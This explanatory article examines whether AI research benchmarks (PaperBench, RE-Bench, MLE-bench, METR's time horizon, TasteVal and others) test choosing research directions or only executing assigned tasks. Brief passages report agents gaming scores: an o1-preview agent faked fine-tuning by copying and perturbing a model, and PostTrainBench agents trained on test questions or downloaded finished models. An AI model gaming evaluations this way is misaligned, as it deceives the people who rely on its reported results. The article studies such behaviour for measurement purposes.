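# Do AI research benchmarks measure choosing what to investigate, or only carrying out given tasks?

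## What it means to set the direction of research

AI research benchmarks are standard tests of how well an AI system does a researcher's work. The system is usually an agent, a language model that works in steps with tools such as a code interpreter, files and search. Some benchmarks ask the agent to reproduce a published paper. Others enter it in a machine-learning contest, or give it a few hours to raise a program's score as much as it can. Companies and forecasters treat the results as a sign of how close AI is to doing research on its own, especially research on AI. Whether the results support that conclusion depends on how much of the research the agent had to decide for itself.

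In a hypothetical project, a laboratory trains its language model further on medical notes, and afterwards the model answers medical questions better but does sums worse. In one version, a supervisor asks a junior colleague to restore the model's arithmetic by mixing some of the old training data into the new, and to report the score on a fixed set of 1,000 sums by the end of the month. In the other version, nobody has assigned the problem. A researcher notices the bad sums while looking for something else and wonders whether they are worth a month of her time. Both versions may end in the same code and chart, but different people will have made the decisions along the way.

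| Decision | The supervisor assigns the project | The researcher starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Which area gets resources | Supervisor, who has already set aside the month and the computers | Researcher, who weighs it against everything else she could do |
| Which question to ask | Supervisor: how to win back the arithmetic | Researcher: perhaps that, perhaps what further training overwrites in a model |
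| What counts as an answer | Supervisor: the score on the 1,000 sums | Researcher: a score, or an explanation that predicts which other skills will suffer |
| Which approach or experiment comes next | Shared: the supervisor names the method, the colleague picks the mixtures and their order | Researcher |
| When to stop or change course | Supervisor, by setting the deadline | Researcher |
| How to implement | Colleague | Researcher |

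Setting the direction of research means deciding what to investigate, what would count as an answer, and when to change course or stop. Executing a task means carrying out work after someone else has fixed the question and the standard of success. A junior colleague who is given both is executing a task, even if they do it brilliantly. A researcher who has to set the direction first then has much the same work to do.

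The difference between setting a direction and carrying out a task is a matter of degree. Even the colleague decides which mixture to try first and what a disappointing result means, and if ten mixtures fail, he may begin to suspect the 1,000 sums instead of the model. Once he tells the supervisor so, he is helping to set the direction. Hamming (1986) gave a real example in *You and Your Research*, a talk about his decades as a mathematician at Bell Labs. He had taken on a military calculation that the best analog computers could not do, and his digital machine was getting the answer by a crude method. Then he realized that every analog laboratory would search his report for flaws, and that the more interesting job was to prove that a digital machine could beat theirs. He worked out an elegant method, which was later named after him. It produced the same numbers, but Hamming had changed the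 purpose of a task that someone else had assigned.

Some benchmark designers have divided this gradation into levels. *ASI-Bench* (2026) distinguishes between following a given procedure, identifying the right method, and building a whole workflow unaided. Its levels track how much an agent depends on methods that people supply, which mostly corresponds to the fourth decision in the table. The levels in *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) extend further, from well-defined subtasks under human guidance to tasks that call for an agent that can define problems by itself. This highest level contains 13% of the 82 tasks. Yet all 82 come with written instructions and a test script, so somebody had decided what would count as success before the agent began.

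### Research taste

Researchers call the judgment behind these decisions research taste. It is a sense, before the results are in, of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Hamming's talk is a famous account of choosing problems. He wanted to know why so few scientists do work that anyone remembers, and for a while he ate lunch with the Bell Labs chemists and questioned them. He first asked what the important problems of their field were and, after a week or so, which of those they were working on. Later he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work was unimportant and unlikely to lead to anything important, and they stopped welcoming him. That autumn one of them, Dave McCall, told him that he had thought about the question all summer, and McCall went on to head his department. Hamming took this as support for asking the question, but the support is weak because McCall also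 said that he had not changed his research.

Hamming considered a problem important only if "you have a reasonable attack" on it. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would have enormous consequences, but he thought them unimportant because nobody knew how to begin. Nobody at Bell Labs worked on them while he was there. A problem can therefore become important as soon as somebody finds a way to approach it. By his account, great scientists keep some 10 to 20 important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. He also granted that beginners may have little say in what they work on, and that even successful people have only some choice.

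A later note by an AI researcher, Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, defines taste narrowly, as roughly the ability to choose good problems, and explains why it is hard to acquire. Finding out whether an idea was good often takes months of work, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. Olah's remedy is to collect cheaper and noisier feedback, for instance by having a mentor rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10. Anyone who wants to test an AI system's taste has the same difficulty and tends to reach for the same remedy. How noisy it can be is plain from a reply that Olah reprints: the researcher Christian Szegedy said that most of his errors came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected. (Olah saw much truth in this but warned of survivorship bias.)

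*TastyBench*, a research note of December 2025, uses "taste" more broadly, to mean the judgment that guides any open-ended decision in a project, and divides it into two kinds. Strategic taste is choosing a good problem and noticing when an odd result deserves its own project. Tactical taste is designing experiments that distinguish between hypotheses and interpreting results that could mean several things. Tactical taste is close to what Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, call experimental taste, which is choosing and interpreting experiments once someone has supplied the problem. In the invented project, the colleague needs tactical taste to choose his mixtures well, but only the researcher needs strategic taste.

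Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that selecting a problem is "categorically different from problem solving". They use the example of the search for solid electrolytes for batteries. Software can now propose materials to fit almost any property a chemist names, but a chemist still has to decide whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture most holds the field back. That decision requires a view of what the field needs and what a laboratory has the resources to test. The example shows that the early decisions draw on knowledge the later ones don't need, but it is weaker evidence that the two skills are separate. On Hamming's definition, knowing how one would attack a problem is part of knowing whether to choose it, so a person with no tactical sense would also choose badly. How closely the two skills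 are linked in language models has to be tested by experiment, and *TastyBench* lists this among its open questions.

### The parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. The arithmetic project would make a passable benchmark. The phenomenon might be "skill at machine-learning research", the task would be the supervisor's instructions, and the metric would be the share of the 1,000 sums that the repaired model gets right.

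The usual definitions of an agent require only some independence. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) uses an old definition of an agent as a system that acts autonomously in some environment to meet its design objectives. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) require that the system, not a human, select the next action within at least one stage of research. Neither definition requires the agent to choose its own objectives, so an agent can meet both without setting the direction of research.

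A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. It may let the model search the literature and run code, store its notes, or have a second copy of the model criticise the first copy's work. Better scaffolds can raise scores, so a score measures the model and scaffold together. Scaffolds help less with choosing the problem, which, as Bisht and colleagues point out, happens before the scaffold starts running.

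A verifier is a program that scores a submission automatically against a fixed criterion. For the sums, it would be a few lines of code, and for a mathematical proof, it is a proof assistant that checks every step. Ding and colleagues argue that machine discoveries are trustworthy exactly when a verifier, rather than the model's own assessment, determines what counts. That is a strong reason to build benchmarks around verifiers, but someone must write the criterion first, and whoever writes it has made the third decision in the table.

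Ground truth is whatever the benchmark treats as the right answer. In arithmetic, the right answer is not in dispute. When the test is to pick the better of two research proposals, it may be a measured outcome, an expert's preference, or the number of citations that later papers received, and these may disagree. Designers commonly hide the ground truth from the agent being tested. In the setup that *AI Research Preference Models* describes, the agent may compute a practice score to guide its work, but it is graded by comparing its submission with labels it never sees.

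A baseline is a reference performance, such as that of a human expert or a deliberately crude attempt. A score of 80% is a large improvement over a crude attempt that gets 20%, but a negligible one over a crude attempt that gets 79%. Few baselines exist for taste. *TastyBench* has no human baseline and acknowledges that it is unclear whether people are good at the task it gives models.

Contamination occurs when a test's answers are in a model's training data or on pages the model can search. Research benchmarks are especially prone to it because research questions with known answers are easiest to find in the published literature, which models are trained on. A model that correctly picks which of two old ideas worked out may be using judgment or recalling the paper.

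### When a score measures a decision

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take its score to show. Formal ways of assessing it come from psychological testing, which studies things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Suppose a teacher uses a page of written problems to find out which pupils can reason about numbers. A pupil who reasons well but reads slowly does badly, while one who reasons poorly does well because he saw the same problems last week. If every problem needs only addition, the teacher also learns nothing about division, even if all the pupils earned their marks fairly.

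Tests of AI have the same problems. Bisht and colleagues cite models that reached top scores on questions about chest X-rays without seeing the X-rays. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Their sample ends in 2024 and so misses most of the research benchmarks of the past two years, but their advice applies to those too. They recommend measuring each component of an ability separately, and research ability has at least the six components in the table.

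A benchmark can measure one of those six decisions only if it leaves the decision to the agent and its score depends on how well the agent makes it. If the instructions name the 1,000 sums, the task is like the teacher's page of addition, and the score doesn't indicate whether the agent would have found a sensible measure of success for itself. The second condition is easier to overlook. A benchmark could let an agent investigate anything it liked, then score it only on whether the code ran and the write-up had all its sections. A foolish choice of question would not lower that score.

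Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because the ground truth may be poor. If citations decide which question was better, an agent may do well by spotting what is fashionable. Automatic scoring also requires a criterion fixed in advance, which is harder to set when a benchmark leaves more of the early decisions open. Designers who want clean scores therefore have a reason to specify the goal themselves. *InquiTree* (2026) describes the result in benchmarks built around running code, which cast the agent as "a technician rather than an autonomous investigator".

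### Why the difference matters

How broad a mandate an agent can usefully have depends on how well it chooses questions. An agent that is only a good technician can take on a question that comes with a measure of success and a deadline. Giving an agent a budget and a field and asking it to find something worth knowing makes sense only if it also chooses well. Feedback on such choices is slow, so a laboratory could use months of computing before it noticed that its agent chose badly. Bisht and colleagues favour what they call a co-scientist, an arrangement in which people keep at least one of four jobs: specifying the problem, operating the instruments, carrying out the experiments or interpreting the results. They also cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics under study shrank by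 4.63%. People picked those topics, so the figures are weak evidence of how agents would choose, but they do suggest that faster execution can go along with a narrower choice of questions.

Forecasts of automated AI research also depend on this difference. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which tries to predict when AI will overtake human researchers and how fast it will then improve, treats the automation of coding and the automation of research taste as separate stages. Automated coding lets a project implement experiments faster, while automated taste makes it better at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Once coding is automated, further gains in coding matter less and less because the project runs short of computing power for experiments, and progress then depends heavily on how much it learns from each one. In the model's fastest scenarios,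 improvements in taste alone are enough to make each doubling of AI capabilities quicker than the last.

The model represents taste as one skill that includes choosing both directions and experiments. If a benchmark tests only the choice of experiments, using it in such a forecast requires assuming that the choice of directions improves at the same pace. Jaffe and Sherburn, who have tried this, say their forecasts are upper bounds if the choice of directions improves more slowly.

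## Benchmarks that fix both the question and the score

Most tests of AI research ability resemble the supervisor's version of the arithmetic project. Somebody picks the problem and writes down how to score the result before the agent starts. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list a dozen benchmarks and experiments of this kind and attribute the design's appeal to automatic scoring, which is objective, repeatable and cheap to run at scale. The designers differ in how much of the method they supply. Some give the agent a complete paper to replicate, while others give it little more than a score to raise.

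### Replicating a published paper

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) built *PaperBench* from 20 papers that ICML, a machine-learning conference, highlighted in 2024. An agent receives a paper and a sheet of clarifications, and must write code from scratch that reproduces the main results. It may search the web but may not look at the original code. The benchmark then runs the agent's code on a fresh machine, and a language model grades the outcome against a rubric that divides the replication into small pass-or-fail items. The papers' authors helped write the rubrics, which contain 8,316 items in total.

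One of the 20 papers, *What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024), is about the problem in the arithmetic example. It studies language models that lose old abilities when they are trained to correct new errors. The usual remedy is to mix in random samples of the old training data. Jin and Ren tried to forecast which old examples a model would forget, so that they could mix in those instead. Their more interpretable method forecast reasonably well for BART models but failed for T5 models. A less interpretable method forecast better.

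An agent that has to replicate this paper is given the research area and the question. It doesn't have to come up with perhaps the most original step in the project, which was deciding to forecast forgetting rather than simply tune the random mixture.

The examiners have decided what counts as an answer, but the agent never sees their rubric, so it has to guess from the paper which results matter most. That takes some judgment, though only about what Jin and Ren thought important. Their method fails on T5, and the paper reports this as a finding, so a faithful replication should fail there too. An agent that got the method to work on T5 would have made a discovery, but the rubric would have no item for it.

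The paper also describes the experiments, so the agent mainly chooses their order and which ones to skip if time runs short. It has more say over when to stop, but the first agents used it badly. Most ended their runs early, claiming either that they had finished or that they had hit a problem they couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues then tried a scaffold that stopped agents from finishing early and pushed them to work in small steps. OpenAI's o1 improved its score from 13.2% to 24.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. So the decision to stop can affect a PaperBench score, but o1 gained when people took that decision away from it. The rest of the agent's work is implementation, and there is a lot of it. On three of the papers, doctoral students in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for o1.

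*CORE-Bench*, by Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), leaves the agent less to decide. It covers 90 papers from computer science, social science and medicine. The agent receives the original code and data, and has to get the code running and answer questions about the output, such as the value of a particular result. It decides only the implementation, which is largely a matter of installing other people's software. The best agent in 2024 solved 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Kapoor declared the benchmark solved, after Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95% using the Claude Code scaffold, with some of the grading corrected by hand. The same model had scored 42% with the benchmark's original scaffold. The rise is good evidence that agents can now run unfamiliar research software, but the benchmark doesn't test the other five decisions.

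### Contests and timed engineering

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a set of data. The agent gets a contest's description and training data and usually has 24 hours. It predicts answers it can't see, and its score is ranked against those of the original human entrants. The agent can use any kind of model and divide its time as it likes, but the contest's sponsor has already decided what to predict and how to measure error. In the first trials, o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the contests, and by January 2026 an agent called ML-Master 2.0 had reached 56.4%. Entrants often publish their methods after a contest ends, so an agent may choose a good approach because its model's training data included one.

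*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) was the first of these benchmarks to give agents and human experts the same time limit and workspace. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and contains seven machine-learning engineering problems. METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

In one of the seven problems, the agent receives a working program that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new examples) and must make the program run as fast as possible without changing what it does. The score depends on the logarithm of the running time, so a cut from 400 seconds to 200 improves the score as much as a cut from 200 to 100. METR gives the original program a score of 0 and a strong reference solution a score of 1.

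METR made the first two decisions when it wrote this problem. A laboratory might first ask whether the program is worth speeding up, or whether a different training method would make it unnecessary, but an agent can't raise its score by considering either question. METR also decided what counts as an answer. One agent based on o1-preview skipped the training, copied the original model and altered its parameters slightly to look as if training had taken place. METR's researchers treated this as cheating because they knew what the score was meant to measure. The timing alone could not distinguish the copied model from faster training.

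After that, the agent chooses how to work. It can measure where the time goes, load the data differently or rewrite a slow routine, in any order, and time the program after each change to see whether it helped. It can drop an approach at any point. It has no reason to stop before the deadline, because finishing early doesn't raise its score. A real laboratory would want to use the remaining hours for another project.

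When both sides had two hours in total per problem, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. Researchers still use fixed tasks of this sort. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study published in November, people had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning program with help from one of two randomly assigned AI models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight. Because everyone had the same task, the comparison isolates how much faster the newer model made the work, but it doesn't measure whether better models lead people to choose better work.

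### Improving on published results

The newest group of benchmarks comes closest to the look of research, because the agent has to beat a result that researchers have published or find a better method. Lupidi and colleagues (2026) drew the 20 tasks of *AIRS-Bench* from papers that held the best known result on some dataset. As *AI Research Preference Models* describes the set-up, the agent receives the problem, the data, the metric and 24 hours on one powerful chip, but no code to start from. It returns predictions, and its score is

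$$\text{score} = \frac{\phi(s) - \phi(s_{\text{worst}})}{\phi(s_{\text{record}}) - \phi(s_{\text{worst}})}, \qquad \phi(s) = -\log_{10}|s - s_{\text{perfect}}|$$

Here $s$ is the agent's result, $s_{\text{worst}}$ the worst result of any agent, $s_{\text{record}}$ the published record and $s_{\text{perfect}}$ the best result possible. Because of the logarithm, halving the remaining error adds the same amount to the score however large that error is. If the worst agent classified 50% of cases correctly and the record were 90%, an agent that got 80% right would score 0.57. One that got 95% right would score 1.43, and any score above 1 beats the record.

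In the first trials, agents beat the record on four tasks and fell short on sixteen. In 2026 an agent built on a small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, averaged 0.684. It averaged 0.729 with an added component that chose which of its ideas to run. The strongest models would probably do better.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank and colleagues, 2026) leaves even more of the method to the agent. The agent receives a small language model that has learned only to predict text, the name of a test to improve it on, and ten hours on one chip. It has to decide what training data to find or create and how to use them, then return the improved model. The best agent in the first trials averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had trained to follow instructions. On one test of calling software functions, however, an agent trained a model to score 89%, while the developer's version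 scored 67%.

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu and colleagues, 2026) comes nearer to testing invention, because the agent must devise an improvement to a known method. Kirgis and colleagues consider it the closest of these benchmarks to their own tests of open-ended research. But the agent may edit only a narrow part of the code, and a program scores the result against human experts' baselines.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in separating the choice of what to try from everything else. Each of its 18 tasks supplies a description, working code, the code's current results and a list of files the agent may edit. The agent proposes an idea, a shared code editor implements it, and a shared system runs the experiment and reports the result. After 100 such steps, the system takes the version that did best in practice runs and scores it once on hidden test data. Because all scaffolds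 use the same editor and system, differences between them mainly reflect how they choose the next idea.

In all eight benchmarks, people set the research area, the question and what counts as an answer. The AI's freedom to choose an approach varies a good deal from one benchmark to another.

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | Room for choosing an approach | What sets the score |
|---|---|---|---|
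| CORE-Bench | A paper's code and data | Almost none | Correct answers about the output |
| PaperBench | A paper without its code | Order and priority of the paper's experiments | Rubric items passed |
| MLS-Bench | A known method | Changes within a narrow part of the code | Performance against human baselines |
| FML-bench | Working code and its results | Changes to the listed files | Improvement on hidden test data |
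| RE-Bench | Usually a starting program | Any change the rules allow | Performance against a reference solution |
| MLE-bench | A contest's description and data | Any method of prediction | Place among human entrants |
| AIRS-Bench | A problem, data and a metric | Any method of prediction | Closeness to the published record |
| PostTrainBench | A small model and a target test | Any training data and method the rules allow | The trained model's result on the test |

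### METR's time horizon

Scores on such different scales are hard to compare, so METR converts performance on many tasks into a length of time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks come from RE-Bench and two other collections, and are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

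To find how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to complete it as fast as they can and averages the successful times. (The average is a geometric mean, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating.) Where nobody has a reliable time, METR uses an expert's estimate. The model then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The formula in a March 2026 note on modelling choices by METR (2026) amounts to

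$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of eight hours and a $\beta$ of 1 would have a 50% chance at an eight-hour task, an 80% chance at a two-hour task and a one-in-three chance at a 16-hour task. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people. It isn't the time the agent spends, which is usually several times shorter.

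When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and its successor, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that by November 2026 recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

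None of these hours were spent choosing the task. The professionals generally work from the same instructions as the agent, so timing starts after METR has chosen the problem and defined success. If the junior colleague in the arithmetic project needs three weeks to find the right mixture, his assignment is a three-week task. The time the researcher spends wondering whether the bad sums are worth a month of work isn't counted in any task. A model with a one-month horizon could therefore be excellent at assigned work and still choose poor problems.

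METR advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or contractor with little knowledge of the project could do in two hours. It removes the need for background knowledge to make the test fair to both people and machines. But choosing a research direction depends heavily on such knowledge, including what a laboratory has already tried and what its field lacks. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) also reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. A long horizon in software is therefore a poor guide to skills that the tasks leave out.

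### Messy tasks

METR has tried to measure how far its tasks differ from ordinary work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, checks the longer tasks for 16 "messiness factors". Five concern the surroundings: the task comes from real life, resources are limited, conditions change while the agent works, the agent must coordinate with others in real time, or something in the environment exploits the agent's poor decisions. Two concern mistakes, which may be irreversible or may leave the agent unable to start again. Four concern success: the instructions may not explain the scoring, the agent may be unable to check its work, a program alone may not be able to grade it, or the solution may have to work in cases that nobody mentioned. The other five concern what the agent must do: seek out information, handle a novel situation, work out what would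 have happened otherwise, modify itself, or improve its own abilities.

METR's tasks had 3.2 of these properties on average, and none had more than eight. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict, but they improved at similar rates on messy and clean tasks. The similar rates are the paper's best evidence that progress on clean tasks carries over to research, but they cover only the lower half of the scale, and none of the properties concerns whether the agent chose the problem. The properties that concern success come closest to direction-setting, because an agent without a stated criterion has to work out what would count as an answer.

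### Why the measurement is getting harder

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, partly because models had nearly saturated the older tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged the collection in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that with so few long tasks, the estimated time horizon of about twelve hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

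Longer tasks help, but it is expensive to have experts spend weeks on each one, so more of the human times are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in human times included. The rate of growth changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold increase in horizon may also represent a larger gain in ability at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes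 to five hours.

More money and better statistics could ease these problems of precision. Tasks that can't be scored automatically pose a different problem, which bears directly on direction-setting. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. This task leaves more to the agent than anything in RE-Bench, since whoever designs an evaluation must decide what would count as evidence of an ability. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The article also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements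 fit together awkwardly, but both suggest that the skill lags behind coding and is improving. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain difficult to establish.

METR considers the two kinds of evidence separately. In its predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

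Results from everyday work also look weaker than the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on AI use inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are a rough guide at best, because the kinds of task and the ways of judging success differed, among other things. Nor are they evidence of a weakness in choosing problems, since OpenAI's figures cover tasks that its employees assigned, and the gap could come entirely from how well AI carried out those tasks.

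### Do long tasks contain choices of direction?

A good argument for these benchmarks is that working for a week on a loosely described problem requires choosing what to try as well as implementing it. An agent with ten hours to improve a language model has to decide whether to spend them finding better data or adjusting the training. It must also notice when an idea is failing and switch to another in time. METR's description of a typical long task supports this argument. Such a task is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. On this view, decisions about what to try make up more of the work as tasks get longer, so a model that completes month-long tasks must be making them well, and execution becomes harder to separate from choosing a direction.

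*FML-bench* is useful for testing the reply because its design isolates the choice of what to try next. Zou and colleagues ran six scaffolds on all 18 tasks with the same model, GPT-5.4, so differences between the scores come mainly from the search strategy. On one privacy task, a scaffold called Autoresearch improved the starting result by 0.575, where 1 is the full possible range. The first version of The AI Scientist improved it by only 0.008. Both had the same question, metric and number of steps, so the choice of approach can greatly affect the score.

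It is less clear that the model made the choice. Autoresearch keeps a change if it improves the practice score and otherwise undoes it. The second version of The AI Scientist explores many branches and returns to the most promising. Their average improvements were nearly equal, at 0.192 and 0.193. Autoresearch did well on tasks where small changes often helped, but stalled where they rarely did. Zou and colleagues therefore built a scaffold that starts with Autoresearch's rule and begins exploring several branches once the practice score has stopped rising for a set number of steps. It had the highest average improvement, 0.208, though they tested it on the same tasks that had given them the idea. A person had written the rule for changing course, and a program could apply it using only the practice score. GPT-5.4 supplied the ideas but did not have to judge whether the approach as a whole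 was failing.

The agents' search records offer the reply some further support, most of it weak. Runs tended to end with better scores when they moved further from the original code (a correlation of 0.115) or explored in fewer directions (−0.140), but both correlations were tiny. Trying a greater variety of solutions made no difference. The correlations also pool tasks on which nearly every scaffold improved the result by more than 0.8 with tasks on which none improved it by 0.02, so differences between tasks may hide or create links between how agents searched and how they scored. Early improvement correlated much more strongly with the final score, at 0.784, but the two measures partly overlap.

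A comparison on AIRS-Bench gives a rough idea of how much the choice of the next experiment affects the score. In *AI Research Preference Models*, the agent repeatedly generated 15 candidate solutions and ran one. It averaged 0.684 when it picked at random, and 0.748 when a hypothetical helper ran all 15, without the extra runs counting against the agent, and kept the one with the best practice score. Picking the best immediate result each time thus raised the score by about 9%, so random selection already achieved most of the score. A chooser that looked several steps ahead might gain more, and so might an agent with better ideas among its 15.

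The evidence from RE-Bench is older and counts against the reply. With an eight-hour budget, Wijk and colleagues got the best results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet by giving it many separate 30-minute attempts and keeping the highest score. An agent that starts afresh every half hour never has to recognize that its approach is failing, because the attempt ends anyway. The human experts made better use of additional time, and Wijk and colleagues thought the agents had trouble responding to new information and building on their earlier work. Today's models manage far longer tasks, so that weakness has surely shrunk. But the benchmark's design still allows repeated attempts to replace judgment wherever a program can pick out the best one. Large automated searches on a single metric can replace judgment in the same way.

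The reply therefore holds for the fourth decision, which approach or experiment to try next. An agent that does well on PostTrainBench or AIRS-Bench has shown some experimental taste, although its score also depends on coding skill, the scaffold's rules and the number of attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn designed *TasteVal* to test that taste more directly. The reply holds only partly for the fifth decision. Agents may abandon an approach, but no benchmark in this group rewards an agent for concluding that the problem isn't worth the remaining hours and stopping early.

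Making tasks longer does not make a benchmark measure the first three decisions. An agent that doubted the metric during *FML-bench*, as the junior colleague might doubt the 1,000 sums, would have used some of its 100 steps without improving its score, even if it was right. Agents on PostTrainBench sometimes departed from the question they were given, by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model instead of making one. Both raise the score, and because the score did not distinguish them from good work, Rank and colleagues had to check for them separately. When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open research questions with no score to raise, the agents completed all the engineering but made little progress on the questions.

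## Choosing experiments for a given problem

In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn separate the choice of experiments from coding skill by dividing the work between two agents. The model under test, the Researcher, describes each experiment in words and interprets the result, but may not write or read the experiment's code. A second agent, the Coder, carries out the Researcher's requests and reports the numbers. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences between Researchers' scores come mainly from what they asked it to do.

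The benchmark has eight tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data, fine-tuning language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks from scratch and keep them secret, so that no model can have seen a solution. They published the instructions for one task left out of the benchmark. This task supplies about five billion tokens (word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages, and the Researcher must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is how badly that model predicts clean text, averaged over the nine languages with equal weight. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu.

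In a sample exchange, the Researcher begins by giving each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, including junk text. To fill the Zulu share, the Coder has to go through the Zulu text more than four times. It then trains the model and reports the error for each language, and the Researcher decides what to find out next. The Researcher could test whether so much repetition does harm, strip out the menus and cookie notices, or take tokens away from a language that is already doing well. Every experiment counts toward a fixed allowance of 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Thinking time doesn't count toward that allowance, but the whole run can take no more than 120 hours.

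Two more language models keep the agents' roles separate. One rejects any experiment description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions itself. The other sends back reports in which the Coder suggests what to try next.

This setup mainly tests the fourth of the six research decisions, choosing which approach or experiment comes next. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the area, the question and the score, and the Coder handles the implementation. The Researcher can cancel an experiment or change its approach at any time, but it can't decide to stop, because the rules require it to use its whole allowance.

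### Measuring taste in hours of computing

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field, then directed the same Coder with the same allowance. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

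The main measure is the compute multiplier:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{chip hours the expert needs to reach a given score}}{\text{chip hours the model needs to reach the same score}}$$

Two runs seldom end at the same score, so the comparison uses the lower final score. Suppose the expert gets 60% of cases right after 40 hours, and the model first gets 60% right after 20 hours. The multiplier is 40/20, or 2. By Jaffe and Sherburn's definition, the model has twice the expert's experimental taste, because its choices helped as much as doubling the chip's speed would have. When the model does worse, the multiplier is the time the experts took to reach the model's final score, divided by the model's 40 hours. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, because the experts needed just under three hours to get as far as o1 got in 40.

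The performance multiplier compares final results, regardless of time taken, on a scale where a deliberately crude solution scores 0 and the expert scores 1. If the crude solution gets 20% right, the expert 60% and the model 80%, the model's performance multiplier is (80 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 1.5.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six runs per task. The table shows some of the results.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
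|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Best expert attempts | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

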